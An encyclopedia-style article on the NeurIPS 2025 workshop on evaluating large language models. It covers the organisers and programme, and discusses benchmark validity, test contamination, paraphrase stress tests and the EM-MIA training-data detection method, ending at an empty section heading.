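# The NeurIPS 2025 workshop "Evaluating the Evolving LLM Lifecycle: Benchmarks, Emergent Abilities, and Scaling"

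## The workshop: its organisers, its call for papers and its programme

"Evaluating the Evolving LLM Lifecycle: Benchmarks, Emergent Abilities, and Scaling" was a one-day workshop on evaluating large language models (LLMs). It was held in San Diego on Sunday 7 December 2025, as part of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main yearly conferences in machine learning. LLMs, which chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on, are neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions. The organisers wanted better ways of testing these models at every stage of development, including tests that would still be informative for more capable models than those of 2025.

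A NeurIPS workshop is a meeting on a single subject, which a group of researchers proposes and runs alongside the main conference with its own call for papers and reviewers. The main conference publishes its accepted papers in a volume of proceedings. For example, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 LLM benchmarks, appeared in the 2025 volume. This workshop was non-archival, meaning it published no proceedings. Accepted papers appeared on OpenReview, a public website for peer review, and their authors could still submit the same work elsewhere.

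*Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*, a paper from the programme, first appeared in October 2024 (Kim, 2024), more than a year before the workshop. A second version followed in April 2025 and a third after the workshop. In March 2026, Kim, Li and colleagues (2026) published the paper in the proceedings of EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. A workshop paper can therefore present work that its authors are still changing, and acceptance is weaker evidence of quality than a place in the main proceedings.

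### The terms in the title and the call

A model's lifecycle has three broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of instructions with good answers, and then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. In deployment, people put the model to use.

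A test that works well at one stage of a model's development can be useless at another. The organisers of the E2LM Competition, a NeurIPS 2025 contest on evaluation early in training, report that the scores of small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), fluctuate near the level of random guessing on the usual benchmarks during the first 200 billion tokens (pieces of text) of training. They also report that larger models do not reliably outscore smaller ones in this period. A developer choosing between two mixtures of training data at that point therefore learns almost nothing from the scores, although the choice will affect every later stage.

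A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure or compare models. Bean and colleagues describe it as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. Their example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it agrees with the answer key.

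Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues illustrate poor construct validity with AIME, an American mathematics competition that contestants sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on AIME problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The review also found that 81.3% of benchmark papers used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, while only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

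Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident. For example, a teacher might post a GSM8K problem and its solution on a website that a developer later collects for pre-training. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed took at least some questions from existing benchmarks, and they warn that this reuse makes contamination more likely.

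Memorization is the reproduction of specific training text, or reliance on it, in place of a skill that carries over to new cases. A model that has memorized a problem about 12 apples may answer it correctly and then fail when the number changes to 17. Memorization differs from contamination, which is a property of the data rather than the model, and either can occur without the other. A leaked question may leave no detectable trace in a model's answers, and a model may reproduce a famous poem that appears in no benchmark.

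An emergent ability is one that appears absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, with a seemingly abrupt change between. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) gives complex reasoning, instruction following, multi-turn dialogue and tool use as examples. The scoring rule alone can make the change abrupt. Suppose a benchmark consists of sums with five-digit answers, scored by exact match, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the benchmark score rises from about 3% to 17% to 59%. On a chart of scores against model size, this could look like an ability switching on, even though per-digit accuracy improved at an even pace. Bean and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether particular results show emergence.

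A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, its training data or the computing power spent on it. Loss is the model's average error in predicting text, so lower is better. A common form for model size is

L(N) = E + A / N^α

where N is the number of parameters, E is a floor that no increase in size can remove, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. If α were 0.3, a model ten times larger would have about half as much loss above the floor, since 10^−0.3 is roughly 0.5. The practical appeal is that a developer can fit the curve on small models and forecast the loss of a large one before paying to train it. A forecast of loss is not yet a forecast of what the model will be able to do, however. In the arithmetic example the benchmark score barely moves at first and then climbs quickly, even if the loss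 falls smoothly throughout. Scaling laws and emergent abilities are in this sense two sides of one problem, which is how much about a larger model one can predict from smaller ones.

### The organisers and the call

NeurIPS's official entry for the workshop, *Evaluating the Evolving LLM Lifecycle* (2025), lists seven organisers. Two worked at Google DeepMind, Berivan Isik as a research scientist and Nithya Attaluri as a research engineer. Isik had led a study of scaling laws for performance on translation tasks. Beyza Ermis was a research scientist at Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, and had co-written a critique of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Marius Hobbhahn was co-founder and chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

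The other three came from universities. Diyi Yang, an assistant professor at Stanford, had worked on tests that use programs to generate new questions, to guard against contamination. Rishi Bommasani, a PhD candidate at Stanford, had helped lead the development of HELM, a suite that scores models on many tasks by several criteria. Yangjun Ruan, a PhD candidate at the University of Toronto, had developed a way to fit scaling laws to existing models without training new ones.

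In their call for papers for the workshop, which they shortened to "LLM-eval workshop (2025)", the organisers listed ten topics and noted that the list was not exhaustive. Four concern testing in general: the analysis of existing metrics and proposals for new ones, holistic evaluation (judging a model on many qualities together), benchmarking and the standardization of protocols, and the evaluation of potential risks from LLMs. Two concern the lifecycle: evaluation in pre-training, fine-tuning and post-training, and how evaluations at different stages depend on one another. The other four are scaling laws, emergent abilities, data contamination and memorization. Apart from the topic on risks, most of these bear on safety only indirectly, because a test for a dangerous ability can have the same faults as a test of arithmetic.

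Submissions could run to four pages, plus unlimited references and supplementary material. Reviewers did not have to read the appendices, so the four pages had to support a paper's claims on their own. Four pages is enough for one clear argument or one small experiment, but it leaves little room to repeat the experiment on many models and datasets and so show whether the result generalises.

The organisers welcomed unpublished work and work under review elsewhere, and would also consider papers already published in 2025. Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers were not told each other's names, but this anonymity was easy to break for work that was already public. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025) posted *Physics Supernova*, later one of the workshop's talks, under their own names on 1 September, three days before the deadline. Any reviewer who searched for the title could have found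 them.

Papers were due on 4 September 2025 and decisions on 21 September, which left 17 days to review 244 submissions. The organisers accepted 188 (77%) as posters and selected five submissions for talks. With an acceptance rate that high, the review screened out some papers without ranking the rest, so readers have to judge each accepted paper on its own evidence.

### The day's programme

The workshop ran from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. It had four invited talks of 30 minutes each, five contributed talks of ten minutes each, three one-hour poster sessions and a 50-minute panel discussion at 4 p.m. Contributed talks present papers that the organisers picked from the submissions, while invited speakers need not have submitted anything. The published schedule (NeurIPS, 2025) omits the names of the invited speakers and panellists and the titles of the invited talks.

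Posters took up the largest share of the day. The organisers divided them by submission number into three hour-long sessions, with 1 to 87 in the first, 88 to 169 in the second and 170 to 251 in the third. There were 188 accepted posters, a little over 60 per session; the submission numbers run higher than both this count and the total number of submissions the organisers reported. Most of the accepted research was presented as posters, and only a small fraction as talks.

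The five contributed talks, in the order of the programme, were these:

- *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models*, by Olawale Salaudeen, Florian Dorner and Peter Hase. Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase (2025), who won the workshop's best paper award, separate two uses of a dataset that researchers often confuse. Method evaluation compares training or prompting methods under the same conditions, so that the ranking matters. Model evaluation judges what one finished model can do, so that the absolute score matters.
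- *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*, by Gyuwan Kim, Yang Li, Evangelia Spiliopoulou, Jie Ma and William Yang Wang. Kim and colleagues propose a new technique for membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data.
- *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, by Juan Miguel Navarro Carranza of Stanford. Navarro Carranza (2025) put science questions to two models in their original wording and again in a paraphrase, and measured the loss of accuracy.
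- *Physics Supernova: AI Agent Matches Elite Gold Medalists at IPhO 2025*, by Jiahao Qiu, Jingzhe Shi and seven co-authors. Shi presented this work on an AI system that took the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, a contest for school students.
- *The Measure of All Measures: Quantifying LLM Benchmark Quality*, which NeurIPS lists without its authors' names. *The Measure of All Measures* proposes numerical measures of how hard a benchmark is, how well it separates models and how varied its questions are.

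None of the five talks is mainly about emergent abilities or scaling laws, although both are in the workshop's title and two of the organisers had worked on scaling laws. Navarro Carranza compares two models of about seven billion parameters each, so the comparison cannot show an effect of size. Qiu and colleagues compare one system with human contestants, which measures ability at a single point but does not show a trend across models. The other three talks are about interpreting scores, detecting training data and choosing benchmarks. The organisers did not publish their reasons for choosing these five papers, which are too few to show what the 188 posters were about.

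## Arguments and metrics: what a benchmark score can show

Researchers use benchmark scores to show that one way of building models works better than another, and to show what a finished model can do. In the workshop's best paper, Salaudeen and colleagues argue that these two uses need different evidence, and that confusing them produces misleading leaderboards. *The Measure of All Measures*, the last contributed talk, addresses the related problem of how to choose a benchmark.

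### Comparing methods and judging models

Method evaluation compares methods, such as two ways of fine-tuning a model. A team fine-tunes one copy of a pre-trained model with the old method and another with the new, then gives both copies the same test. The result is a ranking, which does not change if a distortion affects both copies equally. Model evaluation involves no such comparison, so errors cannot cancel out and the score itself has to be right. Salaudeen and colleagues name contamination and a mismatch between test and task as possible sources of bias. Using simple formulas and synthetic experiments, they show that confusing the two kinds of evaluation can reverse the ranking of methods and misrepresent what a model can do.

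An invented example shows the arithmetic. Method A has a true accuracy of 60% and method B of 55%. If a leak of test questions adds 10 points to both, they score 70% and 65%. A is still ahead by five points, but anyone who takes 70% as A's real accuracy is wrong by ten. If the leak adds 10 points to B alone, B scores 65% against A's 60%, and the team picks the worse method. Writing *a* for true accuracy and *d* for distortion, the gap that the team observes is

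(a_A + d_A) − (a_B + d_B) = (a_A − a_B) + (d_A − d_B)

The order reverses once B's distortion exceeds A's by more than five points. Even a large distortion doesn't change the ranking if it affects both methods equally, but a small difference between their distortions can reverse a close result.

Even when both copies see the same leaked questions, their scores may rise by different amounts, and the difference between the methods can become too small to detect. Suppose a random quarter of the questions leak and both copies memorize all the leaked answers. A then scores 25 + 0.75 × 60 = 70% and B scores 25 + 0.75 × 55 = 66.25%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.75. If every question leaks, both copies score 100% and the gap disappears.

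Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) drew this distinction earlier in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, separating whether a model is good enough from whether it is better than some alternative. In a later lecture, *What Benchmarks Really Measure*, Salaudeen explained why the difference matters more now. In classical machine learning, researchers trained competing algorithms from scratch on one task and asked which was best. Once pre-training became common, they asked whether a pre-trained model was a good foundation for fine-tuning. Now they often prompt a single model on many tasks and ask whether it is a general-purpose reasoner, which is a question about its absolute level of ability.

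Image recognition offers good evidence that model rankings can hold up better than scores when the test data changes. Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset of web images whose categories do not overlap with those of ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark. Salaudeen reports that nine network designs kept their ImageNet ranking on the new images. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo, who supervised Salaudeen's doctorate, describes an earlier retest in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Koyejo compares a benchmark to a compass when it shows which of two models is better, and to a certificate when it shows that a model is good enough to use.

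The two uses also differ in whom a mistake harms. Koyejo argues that a developer who misreads a benchmark used as a compass wastes a training run, whereas a bad certificate can expose people who had no part in the testing to an unready system. Regulators are in the hardest position because they often need evidence before a system is in use. These differences may explain some of the disagreement about how useful benchmarks are. In interviews that Koyejo cites, academics found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, while people working on products and policy often found them inadequate for making decisions.

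### When a distortion is the same for every model

The image results offer limited reassurance about LLMs. Researchers could train the competing image networks on the same data, which made it possible to compare methods. Public LLM leaderboards rank finished models from different developers, who choose their own training data and often do not disclose it. Salaudeen concludes that people outside the labs know too little to draw conclusions about methods from today's rankings. Even a correct ranking does not show whether the leading model had a better algorithm, more computing power or training data that happened to resemble the test.

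That last possibility does not require a leak, because a developer can give a model plenty of practice at multiple-choice science questions without including any from the benchmark. Koyejo cites work by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner (a co-author of the best paper) and Hardt, who found that unequal amounts of such practice distort comparisons between model families. Such practice isn't cheating, but it affects the ranking in the same way as a leak that helps only one side.

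One remedy, which Salaudeen also cites, is to train every model on the test task before testing it. Equal preparation makes the comparison more like a method evaluation, but the results then show how good each model becomes after extra training. That is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model, but less so to someone who will use it without further training.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, examined the answers of 47 public models to 3,691 questions from four well-known benchmarks, each in its original wording and in a paraphrase. The two versions ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997 (1 would be a perfect match), and no model moved more than three places. If some models had memorized much more of the original text than others, the rankings should have differed more.

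Xiao and Cheng checked whether their comparison could detect unequal leaks, because this near-match would mean little if it could not. They added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K test questions. Two of these fell 10 and 17 places when the ranking used paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng also simulated a leak that helped half the models on half the questions. The ranking changed appreciably only when the advantage reached about 16 percentage points. Among the 188 real combinations of model and benchmark, 95% showed an advantage of 3.5 points or less.

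The study supports its claim about rankings better than its claim about inflated scores. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that comparing models cannot detect memorization they all share, so they rely on earlier studies to show that the public models' scores are inflated. The ranking result also has limits. The models come from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and Xiao and Cheng warn that reinforcement learning in newer reasoning models can hide memorization from tests like theirs. A correlation across 47 models of very different ability also leaves room for ranking errors among models of similar ability. A move of three places matters little in the middle of the table, but at the top it could change which model is considered best.

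*Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a classification of how test material leaks, argues, by contrast, that contamination does disrupt the ranking of models, because score inflation depends on a model's size and because even training data that only resembles the test in structure can cause it. The exceptions that Xiao and Cheng found partly fit this account. Only three of their 188 cases showed an unequal advantage on both checks, and all three involved large models: Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, and Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Yi-34B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Three cases are too few to establish an effect of size. For models of that generation, the overall order on a leaderboard seems fairly trustworthy, but a lead of a few points does not.

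### A later test: reworded questions and successor benchmarks

In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Paul used the distinction to predict that the ranking would hold on versions of a benchmark that keep its structure, but that scores would collapse on versions that change it.

Paul measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.9 means that two tests order 95% of pairs the same way. Paul found that τ stayed above 0.9 within each cohort of models across 264,761 paraphrased questions. Scores fell on successor benchmarks, but by very different amounts. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, the score dropped from 93.9% on the Verified version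 to 77.8% on the Pro version, and the ranking held. The score dropped from 84.6% to 0.37% between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, two tests of abstract reasoning.

These falls are weaker evidence than they look, because the designers of a successor benchmark usually want it to be harder as well as different, and either change could lower the score. A student who scores 95% in school mathematics and 40% at university may still have the school skills. Isolating the effect of structure would require old and new questions of equal difficulty, but equal difficulty is hard to define for different kinds of tasks.

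The near-zero score on ARC-AGI-3 also applies only to the models tested at the time and does not establish a lasting limit.

Paul also found that two models with scores of 100% differed about 40-fold in how sensitive they were to paraphrasing, so their scores didn't show how much each depended on the exact wording. Paul proposes that anyone who reports a score should label the type of claim it is meant to support, so that readers can check whether the evidence matches.

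In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a procedure borrowed from educational testing, in which the evaluator writes down the intended conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Schmon adds in *Measuring the Ruler* that evaluators must do this for each pairing of benchmark and system, since the same score can mean different things for systems with different training histories. A benchmark that was valid for one generation of models would therefore need a new check for the next.

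### Metrics for choosing a benchmark

A developer also has to decide which benchmarks to run. *The Measure of All Measures* explicitly defines its three measures so that software can compute them. They are hardness, separability and diversity, which covers kinds of language as well as topics. The paper applies the measures to tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, instruction following and agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks over many steps.

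It also proposes a leaderboard index that gives more credit for hard questions. A simple scheme, invented here for illustration, would weight each question by the share of models that fail it. A test might have eight easy questions, each of which 10% of models fail, and two hard ones, each of which 90% fail. Model A gets only the eight easy questions right, while model B gets six easy ones and both hard ones right. Both score 80% without weights. With the weights, A earns 0.8 of a possible 2.6 points (31%) and B earns 2.4 (92%).

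The weighting reveals a difference that the plain average hides, but it also magnifies mistakes in the benchmark. If a question's answer key is wrong, almost every model will fail it, and this scheme will give it one of the highest weights in the test. Any index that rewards difficulty needs a way to distinguish hard questions from flawed ones.

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, attempt this by comparing models of different sizes from the same family. If a small model answers a question correctly and a larger sibling fails it, they count an inversion. A benchmark with many inversions may contain ambiguous or faulty questions. Their alignment score is

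alignment = e^(−12 × inversion rate)

so a benchmark with no inversions scores 1, and one with a 10% inversion rate scores about 0.30. They combine this with two other measures. Consistency is the average Kendall's τ between a benchmark's ranking of models and the rankings from other benchmarks in the same field. Discriminability is

(standard deviation of scores ÷ mean score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

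In the overall quality score, alignment counts for 40% and the other two measures for 30% each, after consistency is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Qian and colleagues computed these scores for 15 benchmarks, using 11 models from four families. AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, scored highest at 0.79, and SIQA, a test of social reasoning, scored lowest at 0.40. AIME ranked first largely because of the formula. Discriminability is divided by the mean, so a spread of 10 points counts four times as much when the average score is 20% as when it is 80%. AIME 2024 also has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes a model's score by 3.3 points, more than the 2-point gap that counts as meaningful in the formula. AIME also had the lowest consistency of the 15 benchmarks, at 0.52, so different weights could have put another benchmark first.

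The results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, are also inconsistent. Its overall alignment score is 0.36, but its scores for the four model families range from 0.51 to 0.57. The overall score should fall within that range because the overall inversion rate pools the families. A score of about 0.54 would move MMLU-Pro from fourteenth place to about sixth.

Qian and colleagues then used their metrics to select about 35% of the questions. The shortened tests ranked models much as the full ones did (τ = 0.93). However, random selection achieved 0.91 ± 0.04, so the clearer benefit was that the ranking varied less from sample to sample. The scores themselves changed a great deal. Qwen3-32B's average rose from 69.1% to 92.3%, while a small DeepSeek model's fell from 28.5% to 15.2%. These results illustrate the best paper's distinction, since the shortened tests are good enough for comparing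 models but their scores cannot stand in for scores on the full benchmarks.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, work on a larger scale and run no models themselves. They collected scores for 158 benchmarks from developers' technical reports on 117 models, released between 2025 and April 2026. Their index combines three quantities in nearly equal parts:

- **Discrimination** combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range with the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles.
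- **Anti-saturation** measures how much room for improvement is left. Four fifths of it comes from current scores, with more weight on stronger models, and one fifth from a projection 30 days ahead.
- **Impact** is the square root of the share of models that report a score on the benchmark, again with more weight on stronger models.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, ranked first with a score of 0.68, and GSM8K ranked 140th with 0.22. As a check, Zhu and colleagues compared seven benchmarks that researchers widely regard as exhausted with five that developers of leading models still use. The first group averaged 0.225 and the second 0.605. They describe this as face validity, meaning that the results look right. Their caution is justified because continued use helped to define the second group and also raises a benchmark's score through the impact measure.

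The discrimination measure is also weak when scores are close together. If every model scores between 90% and 95%, 2% of the range is 0.1 points, smaller than the random error of most tests. HumanEval, an older coding benchmark, has a perfect score for pairwise separation, based on only four models. Developers also choose which scores to publish, so the index reflects their selection.

| Property | *The Measure of All Measures* | Qian and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
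|---|---|---|---|
| Separation between models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Difficulty or room for improvement | Yes | No separate measure | Yes |
| Variety of questions | Yes | No | No |
| Agreement with other benchmarks | No | Yes | No |
| Larger models beating smaller ones | No | Yes | No |
| Use by developers | No | No | Yes |

All three approaches rate a benchmark higher for separating models, but how well it separates them depends on which models are tested. Among the models that Qian and colleagues tested, the best score on AIME 2024 was 53%. In the reports that Zhu and colleagues collected, the capability-weighted average on AIME 2025 was about 89%, and that benchmark ranked only 16th. Developers of small models and of leading models could reasonably choose different benchmarks.

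### Good separation, wrong target

None of these metrics establishes that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. AIME has the highest quality score in *Benchmark²*, but the review by Bean and colleagues gives it as an example of poor construct validity because its setters keep the numbers easy. Both assessments can be right, since AIME may separate models sharply by their skill at competition problems without supporting any conclusion about arithmetic in general.

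Agreement between benchmarks doesn't solve this, since several tests can share a flaw. If five mathematics benchmarks all reward familiarity with a certain style of question, they will rank models consistently and appear to confirm one another. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using benchmarks to judge benchmarks is circular. They argue that their other two measures reduce this problem, but the alignment score assumes that larger models should do better on every question. A test that correctly detected a fault that grows with model size would get a low alignment score as a result.

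Diversity is more relevant, because a test of scientific knowledge that omits chemistry is clearly incomplete, but a diverse test can still fail to measure what it is meant to. Salaudeen gives the example of asking models how many legs the animals in a picture have. The question appears to test visual reasoning, but a model may answer from its general knowledge that dogs have four legs, without counting. Including a picture of a dog with five legs would prevent this shortcut, while adding a hundred more species would only make the test more diverse.

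Salaudeen's second paper at the workshop, *Measurement to Meaning*, is about matching claims about AI to the evidence for them. The lecture illustrates this with GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. A high score might support the claim that a model will answer new questions on the same subjects, a claim about other specialised areas of science, or the much broader claim that the model reasons as people do. Salaudeen presents these as different kinds of claims, with the broader ones needing more evidence from outside the test. A fresh sample of questions would be a good check on the first claim, but even a perfect score on that sample would not establish that the model reasons as people do, because it would not show how the model reached its answers.

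## Controlled experiments: leaked and reworded test questions

For one contributed talk, Navarro Carranza changed the wording of a test and ran it again to find out whether scores depended on the exact wording. For another, Kim and colleagues looked for signs in a model's behaviour that it had trained on a particular text. Both experiments found clear effects, but memorization is only one possible cause.

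### Rewording science questions

Navarro Carranza tested Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions on grade-school science that is unrelated to the ARC-AGI tests. ARC has an easier part, ARC-Easy, and a harder one, ARC-Challenge. Each model answered the original questions and versions reworded by the other model, so neither answered questions in its own phrasing. The answer options stayed the same. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random variation in their output could not cause a difference in results between the two versions.

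The paper measures sensitivity to wording as

Δ = accuracy on the original questions − accuracy on the reworded questions

| Answering model | Questions | Original | Reworded | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 300 from ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% | 6 |
| Qwen | 299 from ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% | 7 (before rounding) |
| Mistral | 300 from ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% | 10 |
| Mistral | 299 from ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% | 6 |

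Accuracy fell in all four comparisons, although rewording also turned some wrong answers into right ones. Navarro Carranza reports that these were a minority of the changes, but gives no counts and no significance test. The counts matter because Δ depends on the difference between the two kinds of change, while the uncertainty depends on their total. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results of this kind, uses

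z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where b is the number of answers that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. If rewording had no real effect, z would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

Mistral's 6-point drop on ARC-Challenge is a net loss of about 18 correct answers. If rewording made 30 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right, z would be about 2.8, which is strong evidence of an effect. If the counts were 60 and 42, the net loss would be the same, but z would be only about 1.8, and chance would remain a reasonable explanation.

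The published accuracies limit this uncertainty, because rewording can only fix an answer that was originally wrong. Mistral got about 48 of the original ARC-Easy questions wrong, so c is at most 48 and b, which is 30 higher, is at most 78. That makes z at least about 2.7. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 2.2 for Qwen on ARC-Challenge and 2.0 for Qwen on ARC-Easy. Only Mistral's result on ARC-Challenge is seriously in doubt, because Mistral got about 75 of the original questions wrong, so z could be as low as 1.4.

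Even if the drops are real, the rewriting may have caused some of them by changing the questions' meaning. In an invented example, the rewriter changes "Which gas do plants take in during photosynthesis?" to "Which gas do plants exchange during photosynthesis?" Oxygen is now a defensible answer, so the answer key is no longer reliable. Navarro Carranza found cases in which the rewriter had added or left out information, but does not say how many. The automatic checks could not catch these cases because they only required a new question to differ from the original and to be long enough.

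A small number of damaged questions could explain a drop of this size. If a model's accuracy is 80% on sound questions and 25% (a random guess among four options) on damaged ones, damage to 11% of the questions would lower its score by 6 points. The experiment also has a bias that makes the measured drop smaller. When a rewritten question kept failing the checks, the original wording stayed in the test, so the model gave the same answer twice. If that happened for a tenth of the questions, a measured drop of 6 points would mean a drop of 6.7 points on the questions that were reworded. The paper does not report the number of these cases either.

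The two models are also hard to compare because each answered questions reworded by the other. Mistral's score fell more than Qwen's on ARC-Easy, but the difference could come from the quality of the rewriting.

Even if every rewrite were faithful, a drop in accuracy would not prove contamination. A model may have learned from other school tests that certain phrasings go with certain answers, without having seen the question. Navarro Carranza did not search any training data for the ARC questions and presents memorization as one possible explanation. A useful control would be to reword questions written after the models' training ended. If accuracy fell just as far on those, leaks could not explain the drop.

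### Wider tests of wording and consistency

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (September 2025). They tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge and MMLU. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question, then assembled 1,000 versions of each test by choosing one of the six wordings at random for every question. On MMLU, 28 of the models scored higher on the original test than on a typical reworded version, five scored about the same and one scored lower. Average accuracy was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

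The rankings barely changed, with a Kendall's τ above 0.9 on every benchmark. Paul found something similar, but the two results are probably not independent, since both papers report exactly the same number of paraphrases and so seem to use the same data.

Lunardi and colleagues also counted how often a model's answer changed. On average, 15% to 30% of questions received at least two different answers across the six wordings. This range helps in judging whether Mistral's uncertain drop on ARC-Challenge is real. The z value would fall below 1.96 only if more than 84 answers, or 28% of the questions, changed between right and wrong across just two wordings. That rate would be high compared with those in Lunardi's larger study, so the drop is probably real. The comparison is rough, however, because some of the study's 34 models hardly ever changed their answers.

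Those models also show why consistency can be misleading. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models consistency and accuracy rose together (0.79). Lunardi and colleagues only partly explain the first result, but their accuracy figures suggest a reason. Six of the weakest models have almost identical scores on each benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, as they would if they always chose the same option, which would make them perfectly consistent regardless of the question.

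The study offers little evidence that leaks caused the drops. More models lost accuracy on the older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant. All six benchmarks date from 2017 to 2020, before any of the models, so none can serve as a control. The study's main check on its paraphrases is also weak. The number of different answers rose as the researchers added wordings, which they take as a sign that the paraphrases were sound, but adding wordings can never lower that number, whatever their quality.

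More capable models can still be inconsistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter score that requires a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

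Much of this gap would be expected simply from requiring four correct answers in a row. If errors are independent, a model that is right 98% of the time will get four in a row right 92% of the time, and one that is right 96% of the time will do so 85% of the time. The stricter score is still useful to someone who needs a task done correctly every time, but it does not isolate the effect of wording. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the variants change objects and layout as well as wording. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 of the 136 families include images and that visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers.

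The exam also overstates how often these models fail on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries.

### Detecting training data

Membership inference, which Kim and colleagues used, is a more direct way to find leaks than rewording. A simple method is to measure how well the model predicts a text, since models tend to be better at predicting text they were trained on. But some texts are easy to predict anyway, and a model may have seen a given text only once among billions.

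ReCaLL, an earlier method on which Kim and colleagues build, measures how much a text's predictability changes when another text comes before it. The score for a text x with a prefix p is

ReCaLL(x) = LL(x | p) / LL(x)

LL is the log-likelihood, here the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token. It is negative, and closer to zero for more predictable text. The prefix consists of non-members, texts that the model did not train on. It should make members, the texts in the training data, harder to predict and affect other non-members less, so a higher ratio indicates a member. For example, the ratio would be 1.20 if a member's log-likelihood went from −2.0 to −2.4, but only 1.05 if a non-member's went from −3.0 to −3.15.

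ReCaLL needs known non-members to use as prefixes, and an investigator may not have any. When Kim and colleagues tried single texts as prefixes, non-member prefixes often separated members from non-members well, while member prefixes did little better than chance. A text that works well as a prefix is therefore probably a non-member.

Their method, EM-MIA, uses this to do without known labels. It begins with rough membership scores from an existing method, Min-K%++, which looks at the least predictable tokens in each text. It then alternates between two steps:

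1. It labels the half of the texts with the highest scores as members and the rest as non-members. It tries each text as a prefix and measures how well the resulting ReCaLL ratios agree with these provisional labels.
2. It gives each text a new membership score, which is the negative of its score as a prefix. The best prefixes become the least likely members.

Better labels should give better prefix scores, which should improve the labels. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical technique that alternates between estimating hidden labels and updating whatever depends on them. Kim and colleagues run ten rounds, although the scores usually settle within four or five.

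Kim and colleagues measure agreement with AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. They also use AUC-ROC to evaluate the finished method against the true labels.

EM-MIA's split at the midpoint assumes that about half of the texts are members, but an investigator would not know the true proportion. In one configuration that Kim and colleagues tried, the procedure settled on the wrong direction and labelled members as non-members, and they say this is hard to predict. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

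### Membership or topic?

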